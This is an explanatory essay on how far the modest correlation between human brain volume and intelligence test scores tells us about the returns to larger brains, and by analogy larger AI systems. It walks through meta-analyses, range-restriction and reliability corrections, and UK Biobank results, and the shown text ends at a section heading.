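# Brain volume and intelligence test scores in humans as evidence about returns to size

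## What a correlation between brain volume and test scores can show

Adults with larger brains score slightly higher, on average, on intelligence tests. Researchers measure this link with a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and equals 0 when two measures have no linear relation. Most estimates for brain volume and test scores lie between 0.2 and 0.4. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 among healthy participants, or 0.29 after a statistical correction.

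That correlation is small to moderate by the usual standards of psychology. Human brains differ little in size, so size would explain little of the variation in test scores even if it strongly affected ability. The correlation could therefore be modest because extra size adds little to ability, or because brains are so similar in size.

The answer matters beyond human psychology because, if a larger brain of the same design would be much more able, minds not confined to a skull might gain a great deal from size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the skull and the body's energy supply limit how many neurons an animal can have, while a computer can fill a warehouse. That passage now forms AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*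 cites both people with bigger brains and AI models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as evidence that ability depends on the number of neurons.

### Measuring brains and scores

Early investigators had to rely on measurements of the outside of the head and on proxies for ability such as school results. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) lets researchers measure the brain itself. The scanner places the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the returning signals, which differ between grey matter (mostly the bodies of nerve cells), white matter (mostly the fibres that connect them) and the fluid around both. Software then assigns each small cube of the image to a tissue and adds up the cubes. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used scans with cubes about a millimetre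 on a side and defined total brain volume as the sum of grey and white matter, without the fluid.

Some studies instead use intracranial volume, the volume of the whole space inside the skull. The two measures diverge with age. In *Estimated maximal and current brain volume predict cognitive ability in old age*, Royle, Booth and colleagues (2013) found from scans of 416 healthy adults that brain tissue filled about 85% of the space in people aged 18 to 28 but only 71% in those aged 84 to 96, while the space itself stayed roughly constant. In an old person, then, intracranial volume indicates how large the brain once was, while total brain volume also reflects the tissue lost with age.

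The test scores in the correlation come from problems such as completing patterns, defining words or matching symbols to digits under a time limit. Test makers usually convert the raw score to an IQ, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115.

People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, a pattern Charles Spearman discovered in 1904. General intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor that captures this overlap. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that g accounts for about 40% of the differences in performance when people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests. Different sets of tests rank people in much the same order on g, though nobody yet knows what causes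 the overlap.

Neither IQ nor g has a natural zero. An IQ of 130 means a score two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98% of people's, and does not mean 30% more intelligence than average. Any estimate of the effect of brain size on intelligence is therefore relative to how much people differ in intelligence.

### Explained variance, slope and causal return

Squaring the correlation gives the explained variance, the share of the differences in one measure that is statistically tied to the other. A correlation of 0.24 gives about 6%. Pietschnig and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose scores differ by 10 points. They write that an explained variance of 16% would tie 2.4 of those points to brain size, and 6% would tie 0.9. (Their figures fit a gap of 15 points. For 10 points they should be 1.6 and 0.6.) The calculation starts from a difference in scores and estimates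 how much of it goes with size. It is the right calculation for studying why people's scores differ, and a low figure is a good reason to look elsewhere for most of the explanation.

Estimating what a larger brain would be worth requires the slope, which is the gain in score that accompanies a given increase in volume. A slope can seem large even when the correlation seems small, as Baguley (2010) shows in *When correlations go bad*, using American data on height and earnings where the correlation is also 0.24. Height explains only 5.8% of the variance in earnings, yet each extra inch goes with another $1,256 a year. For brains, Goriely (2024), in *The Big Brain*, fits a line to 857 members of the Dunedin study, which has followed people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973. The correlation is about 0.2, and each extra millilitre of brain goes with 0.025 IQ points, or 2.5 points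 per 100 ml. Goriely points out that a person's brain volume reveals very little about their IQ. This is true, but it could be true however steep the slope was, if brains varied little enough in size.

For questions about doubling a brain, or multiplying it by ten, it helps to put volume on a logarithmic scale. Let s be the SD of the natural logarithm of volume. For small spreads s nearly equals the coefficient of variation, the SD divided by the mean. A person whose log volume is one SD above average scores, on average, r SDs above average, so one whole unit of log volume goes with r/s SDs of score. Multiplying volume by k adds ln(k) to its logarithm, whatever the starting volume. Hence:

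gain in SDs of score = r × ln(k) / s

ln(k) is 0.693 for a doubling and 2.303 for a tenfold increase. Ryan Greenblatt applies the same formula to the computing power behind AI systems in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

The formula assumes that equal proportional increases in volume bring equal gains, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 cubic centimetres adds as much as going from 2,000 to 2,200. Something similar may hold for AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That rule of thumb is about AI models, so it hardly counts as evidence about brains.

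The argument about larger minds depends on the causal return, which is the gain in ability that an increase in size would itself produce with everything else unchanged. The slope equals the causal return only if nothing else that affects scores is correlated with volume. In the earnings example, men are taller than women and also earn more, so some of the $1,256 may not be due to height.

### The same return with two different correlations

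Suppose that each doubling of brain volume causes test scores to rise by 2 SDs, or 30 IQ points. An average person with a doubled brain would outscore about 98% of people. Suppose also that brain volume is unrelated to all the other causes of test scores. What correlation would researchers find?

The correlation that a given return to size produces depends on how much brains vary. Suppose scores rise by two SDs per doubling of brain volume, and a brain one SD above the typical size is 10% larger. That 10% is close to the real figure, since the UK Biobank brains that Cox and colleagues describe average 1,168 cubic centimetres with an SD of 111, or 9.5%. The SD of log volume, s, is then ln(1.10), or 0.095. Two SDs per doubling is 2/0.693, or 2.885 SDs per unit of log volume, so differences in size spread scores by 2.885 × 0.095, or 0.275 SDs. Because the SD of scores is set at 1, this is also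 the correlation. Its square is 0.076, so size explains about 8% of the variance in scores.

If brains varied by 30% and nothing else changed, the SD of log volume would be ln(1.30), or 0.262, and differences in size alone would give scores an SD of 0.757 times the original. Other causes would still contribute a variance of 0.924. The total variance would be 0.757² + 0.924, or 1.497, so the SD of scores would be 1.224 times the original. The correlation would then be 0.757/1.224, or 0.62, and size would explain 38% of the variance in scores.

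| | Brains vary by 10% | Brains vary by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SD of log volume | 0.095 | 0.262 |
| Spread of scores from size alone | 4.1 points | 11.4 points |
| Spread of scores from all other causes | 14.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Total SD of scores | 15 points | 18.4 points |
| Correlation | 0.275 | 0.62 |
| Explained variance | 8% | 38% |
| Gain from doubling brain volume | 30 points | 30 points |

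A psychologist in the 10% population would report that brain size is a minor factor in intelligence, and a psychologist in the 30% population would report that it is a major one. Both would be right about their own population, even though doubling brain size would raise scores by the same amount in each. If everyone had a brain of the same size, size would explain none of the variation in scores, but doubling it would still add 30 points.

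The comparison works only if the unit of score stays fixed. If test makers in the 30% population reset the IQ scale so that 15 points again equaled one SD, the gain from a doubling would become 24.5 points, even though nobody's abilities had changed.

Williams (2015), in *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, also shows that a correlation can change when the effect doesn't, using invented data on two populations of 100 cases each. The slope is 9 in both, but doubling the SD of the cause raises the correlation from 0.37 to 0.63 and the explained variance from 14% to 39%. The spread of the other causes matters too. If variation in brain volume stays at 10% and the SD of everything else that affects scores is halved, the correlation rises from 0.275 to 0.50, again with no change in the effect of brain volume on scores.

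### Range restriction and attenuation

Statisticians call the first of these effects range restriction, the change in a correlation when a sample varies less than the population of interest. In a simulation by Baguley, the correlation was 0.82 across all 500 cases but only 0.19 among the 100 cases in the middle of the range.

There is a standard correction, Thorndike's Case II, for samples that selection on the predictor has narrowed. In the notation of Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, r and s are the correlation and the predictor's SD in the narrow sample, and R and S are the same quantities in the wide population:

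R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

In the example, S/s is 0.262/0.095, or 2.75. The top of the fraction is 0.275 × 2.75, or 0.757, and the bottom is √(1 − 0.076 + 0.573), or 1.224. R is 0.62, as before, because the correction is a general form of the calculation in the worked example. The top of the fraction is the spread of scores that size produces in the wider population, and the bottom is the new SD of scores.

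According to Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the correction requires that the relation be a straight line, that the scatter around it be the same at every value of the predictor, and that selection depend on the predictor alone. The example meets these conditions by construction, but real samples seldom meet the one on selection. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that this kind of direct restriction is rare and that restriction is usually indirect. Brain-scan studies don't recruit people by brain volume. People volunteer because they are healthy or educated, or because they live near the scanner, and any of these factors may be related to both volume and scores.

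Pietschnig and colleagues used Case II to correct a correlation of 0.24 to 0.29, an estimate for the general population of healthy people, which a better sample could check directly. Here the same correction gives 0.62 for a population that has never existed. Whichever correlation is used in the slope formula, the SD of log volume has to come from the same population. Combining a corrected r with the SD of a narrower sample would overstate the gain.

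Measurement error also weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. A measure's reliability is roughly the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.30, a test reliability of 0.80 and a scan reliability of 0.97, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.26.

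Brain scans are fairly reliable. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Automated Gray Matter Segmentation Pathways*, grey matter volumes from a first and second scan correlated above 0.97 for four of five software methods and at 0.90 for the fifth. Average volumes differed by up to 11% between methods, but a method that overstates every brain by the same percentage changes neither r nor s. *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI* reports a correlation of 0.91 between two programs' estimates of intracranial volume on the best scans.

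Measurement error affects the slope less than the correlation here. Random errors in the scores don't bias the slope in raw points, because they cancel out on average, but they lower the slope in SDs by inflating the SD used as the unit. Errors in volume flatten the slope in any unit, by about 3% at a reliability of 0.97 and 9% at 0.91.

### Causes, and sizes nobody has

The example started with a known causal return and derived the correlation, but researchers have to infer the return from the correlation. If brain volume varied by 10% and size added 2 SDs per doubling, they would find a correlation of 0.275. They would find the same correlation if size added nothing and some third factor, perhaps good health in childhood or a lack of harmful mutations, produced both larger brains and higher scores. The slope formula gives 2 SDs per doubling in either case. Williams warns that a slope in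 natural units describes a causal effect only when the model behind it is correctly specified. Correcting for range or reliability does not distinguish between these two cases.

The example also doesn't establish that the slope continues beyond the sizes researchers measured. In the 10% population, a brain of double the typical size lies 7.3 SDs above the mean of log volume, and we would expect no such person among eight billion. In the 30% population it lies 2.6 SDs above the mean, and about one person in 240 would have a brain at least that large, so researchers could test such people directly. They could also estimate the slope more precisely from the same number of people. In Williams's invented data, doubling the spread of the cause halves the uncertainty of the slope, from 2.26 to 1.13. The narrow range of human brain sizes makes the correlation a poor guide to returns, and also makes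 the returns hard to learn in any other way.

Predictions for much larger brains depend on the assumed shape of the relation between volume and IQ. At the Dunedin slope of 0.025 points per millilitre, a straight line predicts 29 more IQ points for a brain twice the average of 1,160 ml. A logarithmic curve with the same slope at the average predicts 20 more. For brains within 20% of the average, the line and the curve differ by less than a point, which is too little to distinguish them using 857 scattered data points. For a brain ten times the average size, the line predicts a gain of 260 points and the curve predicts 67.

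## The meta-analyses and their disagreement over the size of the correlation

Nineteenth-century anatomists measured skulls by filling them with seed or lead shot, and several used the results to rank races, with their own at the top. Others measured the heads of living people with tape. After the Second World War this history made the subject disreputable, and few researchers worked on it until scanners could measure a living brain.

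Willerman, Schultz and colleagues published the first scan study in 1991, with 40 psychology students at an American university. They took 18 horizontal images of each student's head, counted the pixels that were not black, and used the total as an index of brain size. The index correlated 0.51 with IQ for men and women together, after an adjustment for body size. According to *Brain Size and Intelligence*, a summary that includes the original data, they started with students whose college admission scores were either very high or fairly low, and scanned only those with IQs above about 130 or below about 103.

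Leaving out the middle of the range inflates a correlation, just as leaving out the ends shrinks it. The 40 IQ scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 15 in the general population. Correcting for this with Thorndike's formula, with IQ as the variable used for selection, lowers the correlation from 0.51 to 0.35. According to Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, Willerman's team also reported a corrected figure of 0.35. The sample was also so small that, even if the team had picked the students at random, the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 would run from 0.24 to 0.71.

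### Estimates that fell as the data grew

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and usually gives the larger ones more weight. Gignac, Vernon and Wickett pooled 14 samples in 2003 and found an average correlation of 0.37. In *Big-brained people are smarter* (2005), Michael McDaniel found 0.29 in 37 samples with 1,530 people, or 0.33 after correcting for range restriction. Both covered only healthy people.

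Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) drew on a wider range of data for *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, asking other researchers for unpublished results and including patients as well as healthy volunteers. Across 120 samples, brain volume correlated at 0.24 with overall intelligence. In 2017 Gignac and Bates reanalysed 32 samples of healthy adults from the same collection and concluded that the association is "arguably best characterised as r ≈ .40". In 2022 Pietschnig and colleagues added 57 newly found studies, which more than tripled the number of people. The average correlation was 0.23 for everyone and 0.24 for healthy people.

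| Meta-analysis | Samples | People | Who took part | Observed correlation | Corrected for range of IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 858 | Healthy | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 2005 | 37 | 1,530 | Healthy | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2015 | 120 | 6,778 | Healthy and patients | 0.24 | No correction |
| 2017 | 32 | 2,305 | Healthy adults | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2022, all | 194 | 26,764 | Healthy and patients | 0.23 | 0.26 |
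| 2022, healthy | 123 | 23,403 | Healthy | 0.24 | 0.29 |

### How 0.24 became 0.40

Dropping the patients and the children raised the average from 0.24 to 0.27. Gignac and Bates reason that illness affects some patients' test scores more than others', which would obscure any link with brain size. Children's brains mature at different speeds, which could have the same effect. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little support for them in the data. In the 2015 collection, the healthy samples alone also averaged 0.24, and the patients averaged 0.20. In the 2022 data, Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 for both healthy adults and healthy children, and the difference between healthy people and patients was small enough to be chance.

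The selection also lowered the share of unpublished results. In the 2015 collection, 67 of the 120 samples were unpublished, and their average correlation was 0.17, against 0.30 for the published ones. According to the labels in the 2022 paper's list of studies, 14 of the 32 samples that Gignac and Bates kept were unpublished. Weighted by sample size, those 14 average 0.20 and the other 18 average 0.30. With the original proportions of published and unpublished data, the 32 samples would have averaged about 0.26, so the smaller share of unpublished samples accounts for part of the rise.

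Correcting for range restriction then raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.30. The correction is for the range of IQ scores, not brain sizes, because people who volunteer for scanning studies often vary less in IQ than the public does. In one sample of 40 men, the SD of IQ was 9.3 points instead of 15, and the correction raises that sample's correlation from 0.32 to 0.48. McDaniel had made the same correction for the 16 samples that reported an SD of IQ. The 2022 analysis also needed SDs of IQ, which many studies had not reported.

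None of these meta-analysts adjusted for how little human brains vary in size. A corrected correlation of 0.30 is an estimate for people with the normal human spread of both IQ and brain volume, and it does not show whether returns to size are weak.

Researchers can, with little error, use the corrected r in the slope formula alongside the SD of brain volume in their own sample, because selecting people by IQ hardly changes how much their brain volumes vary. If the true correlation is 0.30, a sample with an IQ SD of 12.75 instead of 15 would have a brain-volume SD only about 1% smaller than the population's.

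The corrections are too rough to be precise to two decimal places. For one pattern-completion test, the Standard Progressive Matrices, the manual gave no SD for raw scores in the general population, so Gignac and Bates used the SD of Australian 17-year-olds for two samples with average ages of about 68 and 69. The 2022 rise from 0.24 to 0.29 among healthy people also can't be attributed to correction alone, because the corrected average included only 69 of the 123 healthy samples.

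### Better tests and larger correlations

The largest step, from 0.30 to 0.39, came from the quality of the intelligence tests. Gignac and Bates graded each study by how many tests people took, how many kinds of ability the tests covered, how long they lasted and how strongly the total score correlated with g. A fair rating means one or two tests taking 10 to 19 minutes in total, while an excellent rating requires at least nine tests that take 40 minutes or more and cover at least three kinds of ability. Raven's matrices can take 45 minutes but still rate only as fair, because they use a single kind of puzzle and correlate 0.68 with g.

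After the correction for range, the correlation with brain volume was 0.21 for fair measures, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. (Gignac and Bates give 0.23 for fair measures in the highlights of the published article.) Attenuation would produce this pattern. Suppose brain volume correlates 0.40 with g and is related to test scores only through g. A test that correlates 0.60 with g would then correlate 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24, with brain volume. In the grading scheme, fair measures correlate between 0.50 and 0.71 with g, so they should give between 0.20 and 0.28. Good measures should give between 0.29 and 0.38, and excellent ones at least 0.38, so all three results fall within the expected ranges.

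These results rest on few people, though. The excellent group had 565 members in 13 samples. In the fair group, more than a third of the people came from one sample with an average age of 69 and a correlation of only 0.11. Without that sample, the fair group's average correlation would be 0.26, and the contrast with better tests would be weaker.

The 2022 data allow a better check. Pietschnig and colleagues graded tests in nearly the same way, but without the criterion for testing time. The uncorrected correlation was 0.31 in 51 healthy samples with excellent tests and 0.19 in 48 samples with good tests. Fair tests gave 0.33, which doesn't fit the pattern, but only seven samples used them.

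Test quality alone cannot explain the gap between 0.19 and 0.31. By the attenuation arithmetic, the correlation with good tests should be at least 70% of the correlation with excellent tests, but 0.19 is about 60% of 0.31. The studies must also differ in other ways, as two samples from one 2019 paper do. Among 596 people with an average age of 45 who took a Wechsler battery, the correlation was 0.35. Among 1,163 people with an average age of 22 who took the shorter Shipley test, it was 0.12. The samples differed in age as well as test, and the younger one may also have had a narrower range of IQ.

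Gignac and Bates made the final adjustment to their estimate, from 0.39 to 0.40, by judgment. Random errors in test scores and scans must have weakened the observed correlations somewhat, but Gignac and Bates could not calculate by how much because only one of the studies they included reported the reliability of its test scores.

### Missing results and declining effects

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals publish strong results more often than weak ones. Small studies are especially prone to it. A correlation in a study of 40 people is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if it is above 0.31. If the true correlation is 0.24, every significant positive result from a study of that size is an overestimate. The average correlation across such results would be too high even if every researcher were honest.

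Pietschnig and colleagues looked for signs of publication bias in the published results for healthy people. Smaller studies tended to report larger correlations, as we would expect if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. One method estimated that 20 such results were missing, and filling them in lowered the average to 0.21. Another estimated that 44 were missing and gave an adjusted average of 0.20. Published correlations averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance.

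In 2017, Gignac and Bates found little sign of the problem that the 2015 paper had raised. They used a p-curve, which shows how the p-values of significant results are distributed. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If researchers had kept reanalysing their data until something became significant, many p-values would lie just below the threshold of 0.05. Most were well below it, as they should be if the effect is real.

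That is good evidence that brain volume and IQ are correlated, but weaker evidence about the size of the correlation, because a p-curve leaves out nonsignificant results. Pietschnig and colleagues also estimated the size from published studies using methods based on p-values, and got 0.24, 0.26 and 0.22. Together, the tests for bias suggest that selective reporting raised the published average of 0.25 by at most about 0.05.

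The correlation has also fallen over time. In healthy samples it dropped by about 0.005 per year of publication, or 0.15 over three decades. The decline was steeper, at 0.008 a year, when Pietschnig and colleagues held test quality and publication status constant, which suggests that shorter tests in newer studies did not cause it.

A small early study reports a large effect, and bigger studies then find a smaller one. Psychologists call this pattern the decline effect. Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*, examined 36 average effects from intelligence research and found about twice as many declines as increases. They cite brain volume and IQ as an example of a real effect that early studies overstated. Steininger, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline Effect Permeates Not Only Intelligence Research, But Psychology*,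 found about the same ratio across more than 600 meta-analyses. In intelligence research, first studies that overstated an effect did so by 0.18 on average.

The drop from Willerman's 0.51 to 0.24 is larger than that, at 0.27. But 0.16 of it comes from deliberately choosing students with very high or fairly low IQs, since correcting for this lowers the correlation to 0.35. The remaining 0.11 is an ordinary error for a study of 40 people.

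### Running all the reasonable analyses

By 2022 the dispute was about analytic choices, since the two teams were averaging many of the same studies. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that researchers usually report only one or a few analyses, which may not represent all the analyses they could have run. A multiverse analysis also runs the alternatives. *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* adapted this approach to meta-analysis, and Pietschnig and colleagues applied it to brain volume.

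The disagreement began with choices about which data to include. A meta-analyst could use adults, children or both; healthy people, patients or both; and excellent tests, fair and good tests, or all of them. Together, these options make 27 possible sets of data.

The team combined four ways of expressing the correlations with four methods of averaging them, which gave 16 ways to analyse each of the 27 sets, or 432 combinations in all. The correlations could be expressed as reported, on a transformed scale that makes sampling errors more even, with a correction for small samples, or with a correction for range. The averaging methods included a plain average that gave every sample the same weight. The team calculated an average for each combination that had at least two results, and arranged the averages from lowest to highest.

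The average correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s. The highest came from healthy children and adolescents given excellent tests, with a correction for range restriction. The same choices for people of all ages gave 0.34, which is below the 0.39 that Gignac and Bates found with a similar method and much less data.

Pietschnig and colleagues stress that 0.40 is higher than any of the 432 averages. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 0.40 includes an allowance for measurement error and the averages don't. But the allowance is small. If the tests had a reliability of 0.95 and the scans 0.97, it would raise a correlation of 0.34 only to 0.35.

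The clustering of the averages is a poor reason to prefer 0.24, because many of the 432 combinations measure different things. An average for patients who took short tests has little bearing on how brain volume relates to g in healthy people, and adding more such averages wouldn't change that.

The paper's abstract also reports that three quarters of the estimates from reasonable specifications were no higher than 0.26. In the results section, that figure comes from a separate exercise in which the team drew 100,000 random subsets of the 123 healthy samples and averaged each one. A random subset contains about half the samples, so its average is usually close to the overall average. The exercise shows that a few odd studies don't drive the result, but it can't settle which people or tests a meta-analyst should include.

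### Which estimate to use

The best argument against 0.40 is that a larger sample gives a lower correlation. The 0.40 estimate came from 565 people. The 2022 collection includes six times as many healthy people who took excellent tests, and the correlation among them is 0.31, or about 0.34 after the correction for range. Selective reporting may have inflated even those figures.

The best argument against 0.24 is that it describes the typical study, in which researchers used whatever test they had time for. About 85% of the people in the graded healthy samples took tests rated below excellent, and a poor test understates the relationship between brain size and ability. The results from excellent tests also agree unusually well, with only 4% of the variation between samples reflecting anything beyond chance. Finally, Pietschnig and colleagues entered a zero for 30 of their 454 correlations,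 because the original researchers had reported only that the result was nonsignificant and didn't reply to a request for the number. This will have lowered the averages slightly.

They conclude that their estimates are an upper limit on the true association, because selective reporting inflates published results. This doesn't follow, because measurement error and narrow ranges of IQ lower the observed correlation, and in studies with short tests their effect may well be larger than that of selective reporting.

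A correlation of about 0.3 seems the best estimate for healthy people whose intelligence is measured well. Cox and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.276 in their preregistered analysis of UK Biobank data, which avoids publication bias because it comes from a single large study.

### Explained variance and IQ points

Pietschnig and colleagues convert explained variance into IQ points. With their arithmetic corrected, brain size accounts for only 0.6 points of a 10-point gap at a correlation of 0.24. Readers could easily misread this as meaning that a larger brain corresponds to a gain of about half a point.

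That reading is wrong, as the calculation of the 0.6 shows. Two people whose IQs are 10 points apart differ by two thirds of an SD. With a correlation of 0.24, their brain volumes differ on average by 0.24 times as much, or 0.16 SDs. In the UK Biobank study, that is about 18 cubic centimetres, or 1.5% of an average brain. Each SD of volume goes with 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 IQ points, so 0.16 SDs go with 0.6 points. The calculation squares the correlation because it uses it once to go from IQ to volume and again to go from volume back to IQ.

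The 0.6-point gap corresponds to a tiny difference in brain size. For two people whose brains differ by a full SD, or 111 cubic centimetres, the expected IQ gap is 3.6 points. It is 7.2 points between someone one SD above the average volume and someone one SD below it.

*Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* (2015), the University of Vienna's press release about the 2015 meta-analysis, quotes Pietschnig as saying that brain volume "appears to be of only little practical relevance". This is correct for predicting a person's IQ, which is a separate question from what a much larger brain would add to intelligence. Without a scan, the best guess is 100, with a typical error of 15 points. If the correlation is 0.24, knowing the person's brain volume reduces the error to 14.6 points. Even a correlation of 0.40 would reduce it only to 13.7.

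Squaring the correlation also exaggerates the dispute. A correlation of 0.40 explains 16% of the variance, nearly three times the 6% explained by 0.24, but its slope is only two thirds steeper. The last column of this table uses the slope formula, with brain volumes that vary by 10% as in the earlier example. It assumes that the whole slope is causal and that equal proportional increases in volume keep bringing equal gains far beyond human sizes.

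| Correlation | Explained variance | IQ points per SD of volume | IQ points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, lowest of the 432 averages | 1% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 0.24, healthy people in 2022 | 6% | 3.6 | 26 |
| 0.30, healthy adults in 2017 | 9% | 4.5 | 33 |
| 0.37, highest of the 432 averages | 14% | 5.6 | 40 |
| 0.40, Gignac and Bates's preferred figure | 16% | 6.0 | 44 |

Raising the correlation from 0.24 to 0.40 adds 18 points to the estimated gain from doubling brain volume. The assumption that larger brains themselves raise scores matters more, because if it is false, the gain is zero at every correlation in the table.

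## The UK Biobank studies

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited about half a million people aged 40 to 69 for long-term research on health. It later set out to scan the brains of 100,000 of them. Everyone gets the same type of scan, so researchers don't have to average results from studies with different equipment. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, analysed data from 13,608 volunteers, about 70% more people than all previous scan studies of intelligence combined. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it hard to drop a weak result or to keep trying analyses until a strong one appeared.

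Brain volume correlated 0.19 with scores on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems without relying on acquired knowledge. It correlated 0.12 with years of education. Both correlations are adjusted for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with a test score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points, and with 0.4 more years of schooling.

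The volume in these results includes the fluid around the brain, so it is closer to intracranial volume than to total brain volume. Using UK Biobank's own measure, which excludes the fluid, Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18. Each additional 100 cubic centimetres of tissue was associated with test scores 0.17 SDs higher, or about 2.5 IQ points, the same slope Goriely found in the Dunedin data.

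Strictly, the 0.19 is a regression coefficient, meaning that people whose brain volumes differ by one SD but who match on the controls differ in score by 0.19 SDs on average. Adding volume to the model raised the explained variance by 2.1 percentage points, less than the 3.6% obtained by squaring the coefficient, because sex and height already account for much of the variation in volume.

The separate results for women and men are an example of range restriction. The coefficient was 0.16 for women and 0.15 for men, both below the 0.19 for everyone. But an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume went with a score 0.13 SDs higher in women and 0.11 SDs higher in men, not much less than the 0.14 overall. Brain volume varies less within one sex than across both, so a similar slope produces a smaller coefficient.

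Nave and colleagues also noticed that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with extremely small or large brains. Even a sample this big includes few such people, so the flattening may be due to chance.

### Correcting for a two-minute test

The fluid intelligence test has 13 multiple-choice questions and lasts two minutes. In one sample question, participants have to find the next number after 150, 137, 125, 114 and 104. Questions they don't reach count as wrong. Participants took the test up to four times, and scores from any two sittings correlated between 0.60 and 0.69, so a single score depends a good deal on luck.

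Dividing by the square root of the test's reliability undoes the attenuation. With a reliability of 0.645, the middle of the range:

0.19 / √0.645 = 0.24

Correcting for a test reliability of 0.60 gives a correlation of 0.25, and correcting for 0.69 gives 0.23. Nave and colleagues made the same correction and reported correlations of up to 0.25, close to the meta-analyses' average of 0.24.

The corrected figure of 0.24 is probably slightly too high, because 0.645 is the reliability of one sitting and the researchers averaged each person's scores over all the sittings they attended. If one sitting has reliability p, the average of n sittings has reliability np / (1 + (n − 1)p). This gives 0.78 for two sittings, which would raise the correlation from 0.19 to only 0.21, and 0.88 for four, which would raise it to 0.20. More than half of the scanned participants had taken the test at least twice,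 so 0.22 or 0.23 seems more accurate.

The correction also assumes that luck on the test is unrelated to brain size, that the scans contain almost no error, and that people's abilities stayed the same between sittings. Some sittings were years apart, and any real change in that time would look like unreliability and make the correction too large. If people remembered the questions, their scores would agree too well and the correction would be too small. Even a perfect correction would estimate the result for a perfectly reliable version of this one test, which only partly measures g.

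Nave and colleagues tried to get closer to g by combining the reasoning test with tests of reaction time, visual memory and memory for numbers. They did this in four ways:

| Measure of g | People | Coefficient for brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component (the weighted total that captures most variation) | 7,511 | 0.18 |
| Factor analysis of the same tests | 7,511 | 0.21 |
| An earlier team's method, using first-visit scores only | 1,017 | 0.18 |
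| First principal component without the reasoning test | 7,511 | 0.10 |

Adding other tests to the reasoning test did not raise the coefficients clearly above 0.19, even though the reasoning test alone rates as poor on Gignac and Bates's scale and the combinations rate as good. This is probably because the extra tests were even less reliable and so added too little information about g. Reaction times correlated only about 0.55 between sittings, and visual memory scores about 0.21.

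### Four tests and a latent factor

Cox and colleagues had better tests. In addition to the old reasoning test, participants completed patterns for three minutes, matched symbols to digits for one minute, and joined numbers and letters in alternating order (1-A-2-B and so on) as fast as they could. The study's headline sample of 29,004 includes people who had only a scan or only test scores. There were 18,426 people with a scan and at least one test, and 8,092 with a measure of total brain volume and all four tests. The statistical method used whatever data each person had. The correlation between total brain volume and g was 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300).

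This correlation is higher than 0.19 mainly because g in this study is a latent factor, estimated from what the tests have in common. The model splits each test score into a part due to g and a remainder, which includes skills that only that test requires and luck on the day. The correlation is between brain volume and g alone, so it already includes a correction for unreliable tests.

The old reasoning test correlates 0.59 with the latent factor, g. If volume correlates 0.276 with g and is related to the test only through g, it should correlate 0.59 × 0.276, or 0.16, with the test. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a correlation of 0.177 in 5,216 UK Biobank participants. By similar arithmetic, the sum of the four scores should correlate about 0.22 with volume. Cox and colleagues also mention their larger sample when they compare their result with 0.19, but a larger sample makes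 an estimate more precise without tending to raise it.

The rest of the gap comes partly from the controls. Cox and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and head position in the scanner, but not for height, genetic ancestry or social background, although all their participants were of White European ancestry. In the earlier study, leaving out either height or ancestry raised the coefficient from 0.19 to 0.21. If the two increases add up, leaving out both would give a coefficient of about 0.23, or about 0.27 after correcting for the test's unreliability. The two studies therefore agree closely, though they aren't independent, because both used UK Biobank volunteers.

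The latent factor, g, has its own weaknesses. Cox and colleagues predicted that the tests would correlate above 0.40 with one another, but found correlations from 0.30 to 0.41. After adjustment for age and sex, g accounted for 32% of the variance in scores, less than the usual 40%. The estimate of 0.276 depends on how accurately the model represents what the tests share.

Under the same assumptions as before, and with a standard deviation in brain volume of 9.5%, the slope formula converts the correlation of 0.276 into 2 SDs, or 30 IQ points, per doubling of volume. Nave and colleagues' slope for brain tissue alone, with all their controls and after correcting for the test's unreliability, gives about 24 points per doubling.

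### Which controls to include

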